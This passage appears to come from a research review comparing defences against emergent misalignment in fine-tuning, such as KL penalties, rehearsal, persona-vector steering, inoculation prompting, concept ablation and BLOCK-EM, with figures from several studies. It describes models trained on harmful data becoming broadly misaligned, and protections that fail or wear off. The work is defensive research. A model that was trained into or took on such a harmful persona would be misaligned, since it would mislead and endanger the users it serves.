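The KL penalty on bad medical advice is a good test case, because it prevented most general misalignment but also reduced the target behavior. The results from Kaczér and colleagues allow a rough check of whether it did more than slow learning. Suppose that misalignment rises in proportion to the in-domain rate during ordinary fine-tuning. If $g_{ref}$ and $d_{ref}$ are the general and in-domain rates of the reference model, and $g_0$ and $d_0$ those of the fully trained unprotected model, then stopping at an in-domain rate of $d$ would give

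$$g = g_{ref} + \frac{d - d_{ref}}{d_0 - d_{ref}}\,(g_0 - g_{ref})$$

With the KL penalty, $d$ was 35.77%. The formula's other inputs are 0.08% and 0.23% for the reference model and 19.75% and 51.73% for the unprotected one. The formula gives 13.7%, but the measured rate was 1.58%. The penalty therefore did much more than slow learning, unless misalignment appears only late in training. Schreiber and Goldstein found that it appears early with medical data.

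A fairer comparison between protections uses settings that reached the same in-domain rate. On the medical data, several ended up close to 52%.

| Training | In-domain rate | General misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 51.7% | 19.8% |
| KL penalty, λ = 0.03 | 52.5% | 10.3% |
| Inoculation prompting | 52.5% | 9.8% |
| Random rehearsal, 5% | 52.0% | 4.4% |
| Selected rehearsal, 5% | 52.4% | 1.5% |

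The stronger KL penalty had looked as good as selected rehearsal on general questions, but when both models have learned the target equally well, it leaves about seven times as much misalignment as selected rehearsal. These are single runs, but the gap is too large to be noise. The table makes inoculation prompting, a method described below, look better than it should, because its in-domain rate among coherent medical answers was 63%, compared with 75% to 77% for the unprotected model and both kinds of rehearsal.

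### Preventive steering

Preventive steering adds the unwanted trait to the model's activations during training, so that the weights don't have to change to produce it. A *persona vector* represents the trait. To make one for "evil", Kaczér and colleagues had the model answer questions under an evil system prompt and under a helpful one, then subtracted the average activations of the helpful answers from those of the evil ones. During training they added the vector $e$ at one layer:

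$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha e$$

Here $h$ is the layer's normal activation and $\alpha$ is the steering strength. The vector already makes harmful answers more probable during training, so the training data push the weights less toward an evil persona. The provider removes the vector after training.

At a strength of 5, this reduced general misalignment in the 7-billion-parameter model by an average of 96.6% over the four datasets, slightly more than the 94.3% for selected rehearsal. The general answers were also more coherent. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the reduction works out to about 98%.

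The models lost more of the target behavior when it resembled the unwanted trait. The smaller model kept 99% of its in-domain rate on insecure code but only 57% on medical, 37% on security and 17% on legal advice. The larger model kept 82% on code and 3% to 8% on advice. This fits the mechanism, because the vector supplies the harmfulness that bad advice requires, so removing the vector also removes the bad advice. Insecure code apparently depends less on an evil persona.

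Steering should therefore also be compared at equal target learning. Interpolating between the KL penalty's results at different strengths gives its approximate misalignment rate at the in-domain rate that steering reached. On medical advice, this estimate is 1.3% for the KL penalty, compared with 0.2% for steering. On code, it is 0.8%, compared with 0.1%. The two methods were practically equal on legal advice (1.2% for the KL penalty and 1.0% for steering) and security advice (1.7% and 1.8%), which means that much of steering's apparent lead over the KL penalty on those two datasets came from learning less.

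An experiment with steering in the opposite direction supports the explanation of how steering works. Drake and Eberstadt trained a 7-billion-parameter model on bad medical advice while subtracting the persona direction. General misalignment rose from 24.2% to 49.7% on average over three seeds, whereas subtracting random directions left it at or below its usual level. Training apparently compensated for the subtraction by strengthening the persona.

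Steering failed in reinforcement learning. In the experiment on grade-school math, accuracy stayed at its starting level of about 66% with an evil vector of strength 1, and fell to 38.3% with strength 5. This is probably because reinforcement learning trains on answers the model writes while the vector is active. If those are rarely correct, there is little good behavior to reward. In supervised fine-tuning, where the correct answers come from the dataset, steering did no harm. It had the highest score on the Faroese questions, about seven points above plain fine-tuning.

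Steering can also cause off-target changes. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) trained three models on data that teach hallucination or sycophancy while adding the steering vector for that trait. Coherence and general-knowledge scores barely changed, but the models' refusal behavior did. With the hallucination vector at its highest strength, the attack success rate on Qwen2.5-7B fell from 72.3% to 4.4%, though the model still hallucinated 77% of the time. With the sycophancy vector, a larger Qwen model's compliance with unsafe requests rose from 42% to 59% on one test and stayed level on another.

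The large improvement probably came from undoing damage, since training on the hallucination data seems to have weakened refusals. Each result comes from a single run, but a provider that checked only the trait and general knowledge would have missed changes in both directions.

### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting applies the same principle with words instead of a vector. During training, the system prompt explicitly calls for the bad behavior. Kaczér and colleagues used "You are an evil, malicious assistant." Because the prompt calls for harmful answers, the model can learn to give them under that prompt without becoming harmful in general. The provider removes the prompt when deploying the model.

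On the 7-billion-parameter model, this reduced general misalignment by only 32% to 52%, depending on the dataset. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the reduction was 61% for code and 84% to 89% for advice, but the model kept only about half of its in-domain rate on legal and security advice. Perhaps the smaller model follows the evil prompt less fully, so the harmful answers remain unexpected and training still changes its general behavior. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

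Unlike steering, inoculation prompting did no damage in reinforcement learning, where accuracy reached 91.0%. It also requires the fewest resources of the methods compared, because it needs no extra examples and no access to the model's activations.

Inoculation's main weakness is that the model may still behave badly when a prompt resembles the training prompt. Dubiński and colleagues found that this happened less when the training answers came from the model itself or included reasoning. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* cites another test, on behaviors other than emergent misalignment, in which inoculation made two of six models more willing to misbehave when a user explicitly asked.

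### Concept ablation and BLOCK-EM

Concept ablation fine-tuning, a method from Casademunt and colleagues, removes directions from the activations instead of adding one. Researchers first look for directions inside the model that seem to represent the unwanted concept. If $v$ is such a direction, with length 1, every training step replaces the activation $h$ with

$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v$$

With the concept ablated during training, the model can't use it to fit the target data, so strengthening it wouldn't improve the fit. The ablation is switched off after training. Drake and Eberstadt report that, in the original work, this method reduced misalignment from training on insecure code about tenfold in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and sixfold in a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model.

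They also warn that removing a persona direction could backfire on bad medical advice, since subtracting it doubled misalignment in their experiment. That result is weak evidence against concept ablation, because ablation works differently from subtraction. When training subtracts a fixed vector, the model can compensate by producing more of it. Ablation deletes whatever the model produces in that direction, so producing more has no effect.

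*BLOCK-EM*, a paper from ICML 2026, penalizes particular internal features only when they change in the unwanted direction. It finds them with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that re-expresses activations as many features, few of which are active at once. The researchers compared Llama-3.1-8B with a copy they had made misaligned using bad financial advice, and listed the features whose activity had changed most. They kept 20 that passed a causal test: pushing the feature one way made the original model misbehave, and pushing it the other way made the misaligned copy behave better.

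During the fine-tune, the penalty compares each feature's activity $z$ with its activity $z_{ref}$ in the reference model on the same text. For the set $K^+$ of features that promote misalignment and the set $K^-$ that counteract it, the penalty is the average over answer tokens of

$$\sum_{k \in K^+} \max(0,\ z_k - z_{ref,k})^2 + \sum_{k \in K^-} \max(0,\ z_{ref,k} - z_k)^2$$

If a harmful feature has an activity of 2 in the reference model, a rise to 5 adds 9 to the penalty, while a fall to 1 adds nothing. The rest of the model can change freely.

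The researchers then penalized the same 20 features while training on six kinds of harmful data, including code with security holes. On average, general misalignment fell by 93% and in-domain performance by 4.1%, while the share of incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points. Penalizing random features had little or no effect. Across a range of strengths, the method prevented more misalignment at a given level of in-domain performance than a KL penalty, preventive steering or inoculation prompting did. The comparison did not include rehearsal.

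BLOCK-EM's protection wore off with longer training, even when the researchers froze all the layers after the penalized one. Replacing the penalized layer's activations with the reference model's during generation removed the misalignment, so the harmful signal was already present in that layer, apparently in features the penalty didn't cover. A new search found some of these features, and penalizing them along with the original set kept misalignment lower.

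### What a provider has to know beforehand

| Method | What the provider needs before training |
|---|---|
| KL penalty on target data | The reference model |
| Rehearsal, or a KL penalty on preservation data | Prompts or examples that cover the behavior to keep |
| Selected rehearsal | The same, plus several deliberately misaligned models |
| Early stopping | A test that detects the unwanted behavior |
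| Inoculation prompting | A description of the unwanted trait |
| Preventive steering | The trait, and prompts that bring it out |
| Concept ablation | Internal directions that represent the trait |
| BLOCK-EM | A misaligned model and a sparse autoencoder |
| Filtering the target data | The harmful rows |

A provider has to meet several of these requirements only once. Computing a persona vector took less than one GPU-hour, and the provider can reuse it for every customer. The features BLOCK-EM found with data on one subject also worked on other subjects, so the provider has to anticipate the trait but not the subject of the customer's data.

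Knowing which rows are harmful helps most when they are a minority that the customer doesn't want. If the whole dataset is harmful, removing every harmful row leaves nothing to train on, and removing only the worst ones achieves little. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) used gradients to estimate how much each example of bad career advice contributed to general misalignment in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. Removing the most influential 20% of examples lowered the misalignment rate from about 45% to 40%. Removing a random 20% had almost no effect, and training on a random 5% produced as much misalignment as training on the full set.

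Filtering can also weaken learning of the target behavior, which makes it harder to compare fairly with other methods. When Paulo and colleagues trained only on the least influential 20% of the data, the share of bad answers within the target domain fell from about 95% to just under 80%, so part of the reduction in general misalignment came from weaker learning.

### Where continual learning methods keep an advantage

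Rehearsal has the clearest advantage when the customer has a good reason to want a harmful target behavior, for example to teach programmers to find security holes or medical students to spot bad advice. In the tests by Kaczér and colleagues, it was the only approach that kept the target behavior on all four datasets while removing most general misalignment. BLOCK-EM may do as well, but confirming that would require testing both on the same model and data.

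Continual learning methods such as a KL penalty or a set of preservation examples also have the advantage that they can be used without knowing the side effect in advance. An "evil" vector, by contrast, would not obviously stop a model from answering personal questions with database queries or recommending keeping users' private data. But the penalty or examples must cover the prompts where the problem would appear, and general safety examples did not do so for the private data problem.

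For reinforcement learning, rehearsal is safer than steering and usually interferes less than a KL penalty. But inoculation prompting did as well as rehearsal, and the math task had caused no misalignment to prevent.

Rehearsal's advantage over steering largely disappears when a customer's harmful examples are mistakes. Steering's worst result in the supervised tests was that the model lost the bad advice along with its side effects, which this customer would want. Steering also keeps the model more coherent than rehearsal does and adds no examples to each job. But the provider would have to know which trait the mistakes are likely to produce, and test refusals separately after training.
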